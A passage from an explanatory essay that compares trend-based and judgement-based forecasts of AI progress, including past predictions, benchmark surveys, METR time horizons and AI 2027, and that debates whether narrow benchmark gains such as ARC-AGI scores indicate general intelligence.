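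The forecasters' simple extrapolations used trends other than METR's time horizons and gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028. One continued the recent growth in AI's research taste along a straight line, and another extended an Anthropic chart of how much of the company's research work AI had automated. The forecasters also filtered their existing model's simulations, keeping only those in which AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 in November 2026. The median date in those simulations was February 2027.

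That last result calls for caution because, in August, even Kokotajlo's version of the model gave a speed-up that large less than a 4% chance. The February date therefore comes from a small set of simulations with unusual inputs. If the model was wrong about the present, its forecasts may be wrong too. The forecasters call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. METR was also uncertain about its estimate, and said that a speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising.

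Not all of the group's revisions have brought the dates forward. In December 2025, it pushed its date for full coding automation back by three to five years because it had a better model of how AI speeds up research. This had a larger effect than all the new data since *AI 2027*. Some changes in forecasts therefore come from changes in modeling rather than new evidence about AI.

Sarma and colleagues find that surveys, forecasting platforms and computation models have all moved towards earlier dates, and they treat agreement between independent methods as a stronger signal. The methods are only partly independent, though, because survey respondents and modellers see the same new systems and read each other's forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also want outsiders to test influential models as climate models are tested, and they advise planners to use the forecasts to prepare for a range of futures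 rather than rely on one date.

### Is AGI a useful milestone at all?

Some critics think no method can work because the target is badly chosen. AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone*, an essay written after OpenAI released o3 in 2025, contrasts AGI with the first atomic bomb, which clearly worked and changed world politics at once. The essay argues that the arrival of AGI will be neither obvious nor immediately transformative, because no level of capability has special significance and companies will take decades to reorganise around AI, as they did with electricity and computers.

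The essay sorts definitions of AGI into three groups and finds a flaw in each:

- Definitions based on *impact*, such as outperforming people at most economically valuable work, describe the world as much as the AI. Nobody can test them in a laboratory, and by the time the impact is clear a forecast is of little use.
- Definitions based on *internals*, such as whether a system truly understands cause and effect, refer to things that researchers can't reliably observe.
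- Definitions based on *behaviour* usually become benchmarks, and developers can raise a benchmark score without making a system more useful.

Older proposals have similar problems. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* describes the "coffee test", in which a machine has to make coffee in a stranger's home. The test is easy to judge, but a robot could pass it and still be useless in an office.

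The essay concludes that a company's announcement of AGI should not change what businesses or governments do. Under one contract, though, OpenAI's board could once end Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology by declaring that the company had achieved AGI. According to *Why there is no AGI*, a personal blog post, the two companies replaced that clause in April 2026 with a fixed date in 2032. If so, the companies preferred a fixed date to a definition of AGI, even though they had the most money at stake.

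The best reply is that two general milestones, the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher, are attempts to mark points at which AI progress itself might speed up. The essay doubts that AI could speed up AI research without limit, because bottlenecks such as data collection and the cost of computation would remain. But it concedes that it could be wrong, that the result might include some sudden changes, and that people should have early warning. It adds that definitions of AGI don't capture this possibility, but these two milestones are meant to. The argument about slow adoption is also weaker here, because the companies that build these systems would use them for their own research and wouldn't have to wait for hospitals or banks to reorganise.

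These milestones are still hard to observe from outside, because they depend on what a company would prefer to do with its staff. Sarma and colleagues suggest more concrete triggers for governments to reassess their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks without help or automating more than half of AI research. The reply therefore defends some milestones, but not AGI as a single threshold. It chooses a narrower target with a clear consequence, and forecasters can track progress towards that target with measurements much like those behind a trend forecast.

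## Which kind of forecast has been more accurate?

Nobody can grade most forecasts of general milestones yet. The researchers who gave even odds of HLMI by 2047 may be right, decades too early or decades too late. The general forecasts that have already failed are also a biased sample. Until AGI clearly arrives, such a forecast can fail only by naming too early a date, as a prediction for 1978 did. A prediction for 2100 will look fine for decades even if it is far too late. Trend forecasts usually look only a year or two ahead, so errors in both directions show up quickly.

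The two kinds of forecast can therefore be compared directly only on narrower events that both addressed, and chess is the clearest case. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed old AI predictions for Open Philanthropy, cites a 1957 talk in which the AI pioneer Herbert Simon said that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took forty years. In 1995, Russell and Norvig published a forecast that extended a line through the ratings of chess programs and got the right year. But they were forecasting only two years ahead and had thirty years of ratings to use, whereas Simon spoke eight years before the first rating in their series. The comparison shows how much a forecast benefits from data and a short horizon, but it is weaker evidence of which method is better under equal conditions.

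One general forecast, due within months, is Anthropic's prediction that "powerful AI" would arrive by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027* proposes a definition precise enough to test and puts the chance at about 6%. The post gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but calls it unfortunate that the company made no intermediate predictions that people could have checked.

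### Early predictions of human-level AI

Several founders of the field expected human-level AI within a few decades, and the dates they gave have passed. In 1959 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range of 1972 to 1989. His guess assumed that someone would build one within a century, which he thought more likely than not. In 1962 he guessed that a machine that could design better machines and set off an explosion in science would arrive in 1978. By 1970 he had changed his guess to 1994, give or take ten years. Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation.

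Some of the most famous failed forecasts are less clear cases. Simon wrote in 1960 that machines would be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". In the same passage he expected people to keep an advantage in rough manual work, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face services, so he may not have meant anything like HLMI. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained other errors, including giving Alan Turing's name as "Ronald Turing".

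A 1972 survey is better evidence than the quotations because it includes people whose predictions weren't memorable. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. The first group was wrong by 1992 and the second, on most definitions, by 2022, but the third and largest group may still be right. The researchers who ran the survey apparently didn't ask respondents how confident they were, so nobody can calculate a Brier score.

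These failures are a good reason to distrust confident dates based on a sense of how fast the field is moving, but they are weaker evidence that today's general forecasts are too early. Muehlhauser found that hype about human-level AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that few experts afterwards treated it as a medium-term possibility. The next boom, in the early 1980s, was mostly about *expert systems*, narrow programs that companies could sell. On this account, the field was badly over-optimistic about general AI only once.

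Some early forecasters also made a mistake that can undermine trend forecasts. They believed that a program that mastered chess would have captured the core of human intellectual behaviour. They expected computers to master chess sooner than they did, but their larger error was expecting general intelligence to come with it. The computer that beat Kasparov did not have general intelligence. Even a perfectly accurate forecast of chess ratings would have misled anyone who shared their belief about general intelligence.

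### The 2016 survey's narrow forecasts

The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers covered both HLMI and 32 narrow tasks. AI Impacts' *Concrete AI tasks for forecasting* gives the wording of the tasks. The tasks include folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop employee, writing a high-school history essay that would get high grades, and having a two-legged robot beat the fastest human runners over five kilometres of city streets. For each task, researchers estimated the number of years until it would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible.

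*Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) graded the survey's median answers after six and a half years. Levermore allowed laboratories a year to carry out a task once it was feasible, so he looked at what the researchers had expected to be feasible within five and a half years. He estimated that they had expected about 9 of the 32 tasks, and he judged that AI had achieved 10, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15. The forecasts had a Brier score of 0.19.

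That is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but most of these tasks were unlikely to happen so soon. A fairer baseline is the 0.215 that someone would have scored by knowing only that 10 of the 32 would come true and giving each a 31% chance. Knowing which tasks were easier improved the researchers' score by only about 0.025. Brundage scored 0.21 on his forecasts for 2017, and someone who knew only that seven of the eleven would come true would have scored 0.23. Relative to these baselines, a large group judging five years ahead did about as well as one specialist who mixed extrapolation and judgement over a single year.

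Levermore also tested whether other dates would have scored better. Making every date earlier by a factor of 1.2 raised the Brier score to 0.21, and making every date later by the same factor raised it to 0.25. A factor of 1.5 in either direction gave 0.26 or 0.27. Shuffling the dates among the tasks at random raised the score to 0.31, which he takes as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. The comparison with shuffled dates probably exaggerates their knowledge, because shuffling assigns confident probabilities to the wrong tasks, and a forecaster who knew nothing about the tasks would have been less confident.

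The nearly correct total also hides errors in opposite directions. In Levermore's assessment, AI progressed faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and slower in game playing and robotics. The survey would therefore have been a worse guide for planning in any one of these areas than the total suggests.

His method was harsh in how it treated dates between the researchers' estimates. If they gave a task a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted their forecast for five and a half years as 10%, when about 25% would have been fairer. The grades are also partly subjective, because a laboratory may be able to do a task without having tried it.

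He also scored only one of the survey's two question formats, and the format affects the answers for some narrow tasks, as it does for HLMI. Researchers gave a median of ten years when asked when AI would have a 50% chance of writing a top-forty hit, but gave a probability of 27.5% when asked how likely this was within ten years.

### Predictions for 2025

A newer survey is a cleaner test because most of its questions had numerical answers. Around the start of 2025, 421 people predicted how well AI would perform at the end of the year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with what happened. On RE-Bench, a score of 0 matches the starting code and a score of 1 matches the human experts' result. Cybench consists of cybersecurity competition problems. OSWorld tests simple computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document.

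| Benchmark | Score at the time | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast missed by an average of 10 points. A forecast of no progress would have missed by 40. The forecasters had some help, because shortly after the survey opened OpenAI announced results for o3 that raised the best score on FrontierMath to 24% and on SWE-bench Verified to about 72%.

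The participants did less well on questions about consequences. They gave probabilities of 60%, 65% and 30% that OpenAI would raise its official risk level for cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, respectively. OpenAI raised all three, so the forecasts had a Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. The participants expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

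People who expected HLMI before 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The group with later dates did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. A year of benchmark results therefore couldn't show which group's HLMI forecast was better.

Epoch AI explains why someone can forecast every benchmark score correctly and still be wrong by decades about when AGI will arrive. Eli Lifland and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differ greatly on that date, and an important reason is that they disagree about how much benchmarks reveal about AGI.

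The participants were an atypical group. The organisers recruited them mainly through social media and a newsletter, and most of those with AI experience had five years or less. Half of the participants expected HLMI by 2030, and this unusual optimism about AI makes their low revenue forecast more surprising.

### How did AI 2027 do in its first year?

*AI 2027* was a general forecast that contained many narrow ones. It described AI automating all coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027, and it included figures for benchmarks, revenue and computing power along the way. Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario, graded its 2025 predictions in February 2026. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* estimates the pace of real progress as a share of the predicted pace. For example, OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario,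 a company reached $500 billion in June, but OpenAI reached that value around October. This took about six months instead of two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that, across all the quantitative measures, actual progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. They grouped the predictions into categories before averaging. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75%, but they consider that a worse guide. In July 2026 they reported that newer data had raised their main estimate to about 75%.

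Some measures differed widely from the average:

- The scenario had SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted.
- METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group had published, which contained an error.
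- AI sped up software work at AI companies less than the scenario had described, mainly because the forecasters had overestimated the speed-up in early 2025.

Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it places in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. By the same arithmetic, a pace of 75% would put them between about August 2027 and the end of 2028. Both estimates assume a constant pace, but in the group's own model the pace changes.

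Later evidence on the *AI 2027* scenario is mixed. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's November estimate of a doubled pace at Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Two weeks later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) estimated that the scenario's task lengths were more than 100 times what AI could reliably manage in real work at OpenAI and Google. So *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most measures in 2025, and its accuracy in 2026 depends heavily on what is measured.

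### Cotra's forecasts for 2026

On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast METR's 50% time horizon for the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. Recent growth might have been faster, so she raised her median to 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40.

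Seven weeks later, Cotra called that forecast much too conservative. METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after the release of Opus 4.5. Her original forecast implied that horizons would double only once more in the remaining ten months. She relied less on the 12-hour estimate, which was uncertain, than on the model's success with METR's longest tasks. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

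*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports METR's November finding that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. If that means 40 hours, the January forecast's median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and the result is right at its 80th percentile. The March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. At METR's November doubling time of 3.6 months, the first error equals less than three months of progress and the second almost five. The January forecast was therefore closer to the November figure than the March guess that replaced it.

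That verdict could still change. Astra came out in September, and if growth continued at the same rate, the best model at the end of December would have a horizon of around 80 hours, which would make the March guess more accurate. Cotra's guess was also about software tasks like those in METR's old set, not the more open-ended work in the new one. Most of the human times in the new set are estimates, and the consistent error in human times that ErnestScribbler considered would shift horizons by more than the error in Cotra's January forecast.

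The forecast would also have changed with a different estimate of the old trend's doubling time. The next table starts from Opus 4.5's horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes in late November 2025 and projects it to the end of 2026, using the doubling times from METR's original tasks.

| Trend fitted to models since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 20 hours |
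| 2023 | 165 days | 26 hours |
| 2024 | 109 days | 62 hours |

Cotra's forecast of 24 hours falls between those in the first two rows. A forecaster who extrapolated from only the newest models would have predicted 62 hours without any special insight, though from very little data. METR's staff were also cautious. In an informal poll, ten of them gave an average 29% chance that the horizon would pass 32 hours by the end of 2026.

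Cotra forecast the Epoch Capabilities Index almost entirely by extrapolation. The best score in January was 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year, so she forecast 169 for December. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, five points above her forecast, which is about four months of progress at the earlier rate.

#### Ten harder-to-measure forecasts

In the same set of predictions, Cotra described ten tasks in five areas. She gave each of the five easier tasks about an 80% chance of being possible by the end of 2026 and each of the five harder ones about 20%, so she expected about five successes. She reviewed them in August, in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), and two AI models did much of the checking.

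AI had clearly done two of the easier tasks. Claude models had finished two Pokémon games, and several systems had perfect scores at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad. A simple two-hour visual novel was probably possible, and a coherent four-minute video seemed close. She found no documented case of an AI organising a child's birthday party. AI had at least come close to one of the harder tasks, writing a publishable paper in theoretical mathematics or computer science. It had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, but critics doubted that it could explain them well enough to write the paper. Organising a wedding for 100 guests was still far off.

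Cotra concluded that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics and video roughly on schedule. She cautioned that her list may overstate how far general ability was ahead of her expectations, because she had chosen tasks partly for being easy to specify, and such tasks are also easier for AI.

### Were forecasts usually too high or too low?

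Brundage's wrong forecasts for 2017 were all too high. Later results don't show the same consistent error, so pushing every date back wouldn't reliably correct the forecasts. The 2016 survey was about right overall. The median forecasts for 2025 were too high on one benchmark, clearly too low on two and nearly exact on the other two. Cotra's January forecasts for 2026 were mostly too low.

Forecasters have also overestimated and then underestimated progress within a short time. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) looked back on arguments for very fast progress in 2025 that he had found reasonably compelling. If they had been right, the time horizon might have reached eight hours by August, but METR estimated GPT-5's at about 2 hours 17 minutes when it was released that month. In a later Redwood Research post, *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify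 SWE tasks*, a forecaster recalls expecting horizons on easily checked software tasks to be about 4 times as long as on METR's tasks. They turned out to be around 20 times as long, and possibly more than 100.

Predictions that growth would slow have not done well so far either. When METR revised its tasks in January 2026, horizons were growing about tenfold a year, and *METR Time Horizons* predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November still works out to tenfold growth a year, though the slowdown could still come in 2027.

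The low forecasts for 2026 mostly reflect a single error, because horizons, the capability index and many of Cotra's tasks all depend on the same new models, which improved faster than the long-run trend. A forecaster who now makes every date earlier to correct for that error would be assuming that the faster pace will last.

### Did extrapolation beat judgement?

RE-Bench provides a fairly direct test. In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues extrapolated from past scores and expected agents to match human experts around December 2026. At about the same time, the median survey participant expected agents to be slightly above that level by the end of 2025, and they were. The survey forecast was about a year closer, although the result was within the trend forecast's wide 95% interval and covers only five of the benchmark's seven tasks. Some of the more optimistic participants had argued that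 new "reasoning" models would be especially good at problems with fast feedback, an advantage that earlier scores could hardly show.

Both methods overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. The trend of Pimpale and colleagues reached 90% in March 2026, which implies a score only slightly lower at the end of 2025. The survey's median forecast for the end of 2025 was 88%, but the best actual score was 80.9%. Many survey participants had expected the benchmark to follow the usual S-shaped curve and saturate quickly.

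The Cybench results support extrapolation, though less clearly. Epoch AI read the few dozen written explanations and suggested that forecasts were too low partly because people reasoned from how hard the problems looked instead of extrapolating from existing scores. Some also expected companies to avoid publishing results that would make their models look dangerous. Extrapolation made the revenue forecasts too low. Many participants expected revenue to grow two- to threefold, as it had in the past, but it grew about 4.8-fold.

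Brundage's small record also slightly favours extrapolation. Together, these cases don't show that either method is generally more accurate. Extrapolation did well when progress continued at its old rate, and informed judgement helped when forecasters had a specific reason to expect a change. Few of the forecasts used only one method. Cotra started from a trend and adjusted it, and most survey participants probably did something similar in their heads.

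The next table brings the main results together. "Too high" means that the forecaster expected more or faster progress than occurred.

| Forecast | Method | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957: computer chess champion within 10 years | Judgement | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Good, 1962: machines that improve themselves and transform science by 1978 | Judgement | Not by 1978 | Too early |
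| Russell and Norvig, 1995: program overtakes Kasparov in 1997 | Trend | 1997 | None |
| 2016 survey: about 9 of 32 tasks within 5.5 years | Judgement | About 10 | Slightly too low; Brier score 0.19 |
| Brundage: eleven forecasts for 2017 | Trend and judgement | Seven came true | Misses too high; Brier score 0.21 |
| Pimpale and colleagues: expert level on RE-Bench around December 2026 | Trend | Reached by end of 2025 | About a year too late |
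| 2025 survey: 1.1 on RE-Bench | Judgement | 1.13 | Almost none |
| 2025 survey: 88% on SWE-bench Verified | Judgement | 80.9% | 7 points too high |
| 2025 survey: 62% on Cybench | Judgement | 82% | 20 points too low |
| 2025 survey: $16 billion in revenue | Judgement, often from past growth | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
| *AI 2027*: figures for 2025 | Scenario based on trends and judgement | About 65% of predicted pace, later put at 75% | Too high |
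| Cotra, January 2026: 24-hour horizon by end of year | Trend, adjusted upward | About 40 hours in November | Too low by a factor of 1.7 so far |
| Cotra, March 2026: horizon over 100 hours by end of year | Judgement after a new result | About 40 hours in November | Too high by a factor of at least 2.5 so far |
| Cotra, January 2026: capability index of 169 by end of year | Trend | 174 in November | At least 5 points too low |
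| 2023 survey: even odds of HLMI by 2047 | Judgement | Not resolved | Unknown |

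## Do narrow gains add up to general intelligence?

Accurate forecasts of benchmark scores help predict general intelligence only if narrow progress leads to it, which critics have doubted since the 1960s. More recently, people who expect faster progress have objected that forecasters who extend today's trends overlook the tasks AI can't do yet.

### The first-step fallacy

The *first-step fallacy* is the belief that the earliest programs put researchers on a continuous path to AI, so that any later improvement, however small, brings them closer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an early critic of AI, took the term from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) repeats an analogy by Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

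In Dreyfus's analogy, a monkey climbing a tree gets closer to the moon with every branch but can't get there by climbing. A benchmark score can likewise rise for years even if the method behind it has a limit far short of general intelligence. But the analogy relies on our knowing that trees are far too short to reach the moon, and nobody knows the limits of current AI methods. Dreyfus's argument is therefore a good reason not to infer general intelligence from rising scores alone, but it isn't evidence that the scores will stop rising.

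Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, found the same fallacy in reactions to the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's Watson and GPT-3. People had described each as a step towards something much broader. She thinks people misjudge the remaining distance because they don't notice their own common sense. Recognising a face or walking down a crowded pavement feels easy, so researchers underestimate how hard it is to automate, and they overestimate how big a step success at Go is.

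She also blames the names of benchmarks. By 2021, programs had outscored people on tests called "Reading Comprehension" and "General Language Understanding", which led to headlines that computers read better than humans. The tests covered only limited versions of those skills, and programs could often get the right answers through statistical shortcuts.

She listed conversational companions among the technologies that were proving harder than expected, but ChatGPT appeared the following year. Her point about perception has held up better, since visual errors caused most of the wrong answers when Kelly and colleagues tested recent models on questions that people find easy.

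*The AI Progress Paradox*, an essay from 2023, adds that the size of some problems becomes clear only as people solve parts of them. Designers of a driverless car can't find out how it behaves at the scene of a fire until it can stay in its lane, so their estimate of the remaining work may grow as the car improves. The essay also warns against counting similar successes separately. Nobody expects a tennis player who wins all four major tournaments to win the Tour de France too. It notes that the tasks AI had mastered by 2023 needed little background information and only a few minutes of thought. This criticism was fair then, but it is weaker now that agents can finish software tasks that take a person about a week.

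### Skill and the ability to learn

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet argues that developers can bring a system to almost any level of skill by giving it enough training data or built-in knowledge. A high score then doesn't show how the system would cope with something new.

People find it hard to accept that a machine can be skilled without being intelligent, because skill is good evidence of intelligence in other people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have a general ability to learn. A chess program may have no such ability, because its programmers did the learning for it. Chollet uses this difference to answer the complaint that critics redefine intelligence whenever a machine succeeds at something. He thinks the critics are right that a chess program isn't intelligent, and that the mistake was to treat skill at chess as proof of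 intelligence. No single task can prove intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills.

He defines intelligence as *skill-acquisition efficiency*. In simplified form:

intelligence = average over many tasks of [difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)]

Generalising is hard when a task differs greatly from anything the system has encountered before. Suppose two programs start with the same knowledge and reach the same standard at a new card game, one after ten million practice games and the other after a hundred. A benchmark of skill would score them equally, but Chollet would call the second far more intelligent. If the rules changed, the first might need another ten million games.

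Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when the task itself is the goal, so he would have no reason to object to a forecast of chess ratings. His objection applies to using those ratings to predict performance on tasks that nobody has prepared the system for.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet published his argument with a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules use only basic ideas, such as objects and counting, so that specialist knowledge gives no advantage. The ARC Prize foundation now runs the tests, and since 2024 it has held contests with hidden puzzles.

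ARC-AGI-3 uses small games instead. At each step, the player receives a 64-by-64 grid of colours and a list of legal actions, but no rules and no stated goal (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*). People can solve all of the games. Scores depend on how many actions a system takes on each level compared with people who were new to the game, so a system that solves every level inefficiently scores less than 100%.

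Scores on the original puzzles rose slowly. In July 2024, almost five years after Chollet published them, ARC Prize was still celebrating a contest entry that had broken the "40% barrier". Scores rose much faster on the later versions. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best contest score on the harder grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 was 24% in 2025, at a computing cost of $0.20 per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the 2026 contest scored 91.25%.

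ARC-AGI-3 went from almost impossible to almost solved within a year. The table gives scores on hidden games, which developers can't study in advance.

| System | Reported in 2026 | With standard software | With software that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best AI at launch | March | under 1% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
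| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | |

The launch score is uncertain, since ARC Prize (2026) announced 0.26% and Zeng and colleagues give 0.51%, but either figure is close to zero.

#### Software and cost

The two columns of scores make it unclear whether the test measures the ability of the model or of the software around it. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model running in the standard software carries forward only the notes it saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already argued, based on results with GPT-5.6 Sol, for preserving the model's reasoning as well. The memory mattered more than the amount of reasoning. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% with OpenAI's software even when the testers set its reasoning effort to "none", as Constantin (2026) points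 out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*.

There is a good argument for the higher scores, because human players don't lose their train of thought after every move. Other software does more than preserve a model's train of thought. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what happened, and use it to plan. They reported about 99% on the public games without changing the models, though ARC Prize hasn't verified that result. Part of the result is also due to the researchers, who knew that treating a game like a physics experiment was a good strategy. This is the kind of outside help that Chollet's argument is meant to identify.

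Chollet's definition concerns efficiency, so ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots scores against cost. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that the costs of systems with similar accuracy could differ more than 1,000-fold. More reasoning doesn't always cost more. With the standard software, testing GPT-6 Astra cost $48,090 at medium effort, where it scored 38.6%, and $26,098 at maximum effort, where it scored 62.7%. At maximum effort it solved the games in fewer actions, so the testers had to run it fewer times.

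Cost is only a rough substitute for the efficiency in Chollet's formula, because it leaves out what the model learned before the test. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels, but it had trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Given that preparation, it learns new games efficiently, but this doesn't show that it learns as efficiently as a person overall.

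#### Is ARC-AGI now just another skill?

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and it doesn't claim that Astra has reached it. The AI critic Gary Marcus was impressed by Astra's ability to build a model of an unfamiliar game. But Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, denies that the result proves AGI and expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks.

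Another possibility is that developers have learned to produce skill at ARC without general ability. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* warns that the test may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzles. Faisal reports that a contest entry with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2, higher than the winning score of 2025, though on different puzzles. A model that small can presumably do little else, so a respectable score doesn't require broad ability.

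*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a contest system that scored 75.56% on ARC-AGI-3's public leaderboard using one graphics card for nine hours. It worked out each game by testing guesses and writing down confirmed rules, with no training on the test games. Frieder credits the result to many separate choices in design and training rather than to any single component. The result is ambiguous evidence of general intelligence because the system learned new games during the test, but people had put a lot of work into making it good at learning this kind of game.

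The best frontier results are harder to dismiss because general-purpose models achieved them on hidden games. Memorised answers can't explain the results, although practice on similar games might explain part of them.

The tests also haven't measured lasting learning. Each ARC puzzle or game is a single episode, so a system doesn't have to keep improving across many of them. *Continual-ARC* (2026) presents a long stream of puzzles so that a system can reuse what it has learned. On unseen kinds of puzzle, saved notes and programs helped agents little or not at all, while training a model on a teacher's moves made it considerably better. Current agents can work out an unfamiliar game, but unless someone retrains them, they gain little lasting ability from the experience, and much less than a new employee would.

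### Could many narrow services be enough?

One reply to Chollet is that the ability to learn can be spread across several systems. In 2019 the engineer Eric Drexler described a possible future of *comprehensive AI services*, in which each AI system does a limited job, such as translating documents, designing circuits or planning deliveries. Together they could do everything a general agent could. If a customer needed something new, other services would develop and test a system for it.

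Drexler's and Chollet's views are closer than they first appear. Chollet says the intelligence behind a chess program belongs to the people who made it, and Drexler proposes automating those people's work. A collection of narrow products could then expand to cover new tasks, because the development process would be general even if no product was. Until then, human researchers supply the generality. If Drexler is right, progress in automating AI research is better evidence about general ability than progress on any list of games. METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI, suggests that some AI research is already automated.

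Combining the services could be difficult. Brundage's customer service agent needed language and perception to work together, which might not be possible with two separate programs. Companies have mostly avoided this problem by building single models with many skills, so AI has developed only partly as Drexler described.

Another reply is that being "general" means little more than having a long enough list of skills. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky thought of the mind as a large collection of specialised programs, and the definition of HLMI also relies on a list, since it requires machines to do "every task". Chollet contrasts Minsky's view with that of John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" and thought AI meant making machines do tasks they have never seen and that nobody has prepared them for.

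The two views make different predictions only if new tasks keep appearing. Suppose 5% of work each year is new and developers need a year to train AI to do it. AI would then always be unable to do about 5% of work. If training took a month, the gap would be only 0.4%, and a long list of skills would be almost as good as a general ability to learn. But much of what is new at work is small and local, such as the way one hospital files its records. Developers may never hear about it, so the system has to learn it on the job.

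The evidence of shared gains also weakens the first-step objection. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, and agents transfer some skills to unfamiliar games, so AI progress no longer looks like a series of unrelated successes. Broad extrapolation is therefore more reasonable than it was in the days of Deep Blue, but it is still uncertain how far the shared gains extend beyond the skills that people have chosen to train and test.

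### Tasks on which AI scores near zero

Dreyfus, Mitchell and Chollet all warn that narrow trends can make AI look closer to general ability than it is. In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) argues that the same trends can make future AI look more limited than it will be. Erdil thinks extrapolation is often the better method for tasks that AI can already do at a basic level. For tasks it can't do at all, there is no trend to extend, and forecasters tend to imagine a cheaper and better version of current AI.

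He gives several examples. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne assumed that a computer could do a task only if a programmer could specify rules for it. Deep learning soon disproved this. Later in the decade, a popular book described AI as a technology for making cheap predictions, shortly before AI became known for generating text and images. In 2016, the AI researcher Andrew Ng made a table of what AI could and couldn't do that didn't mention question answering, image generation, programming or mathematics.

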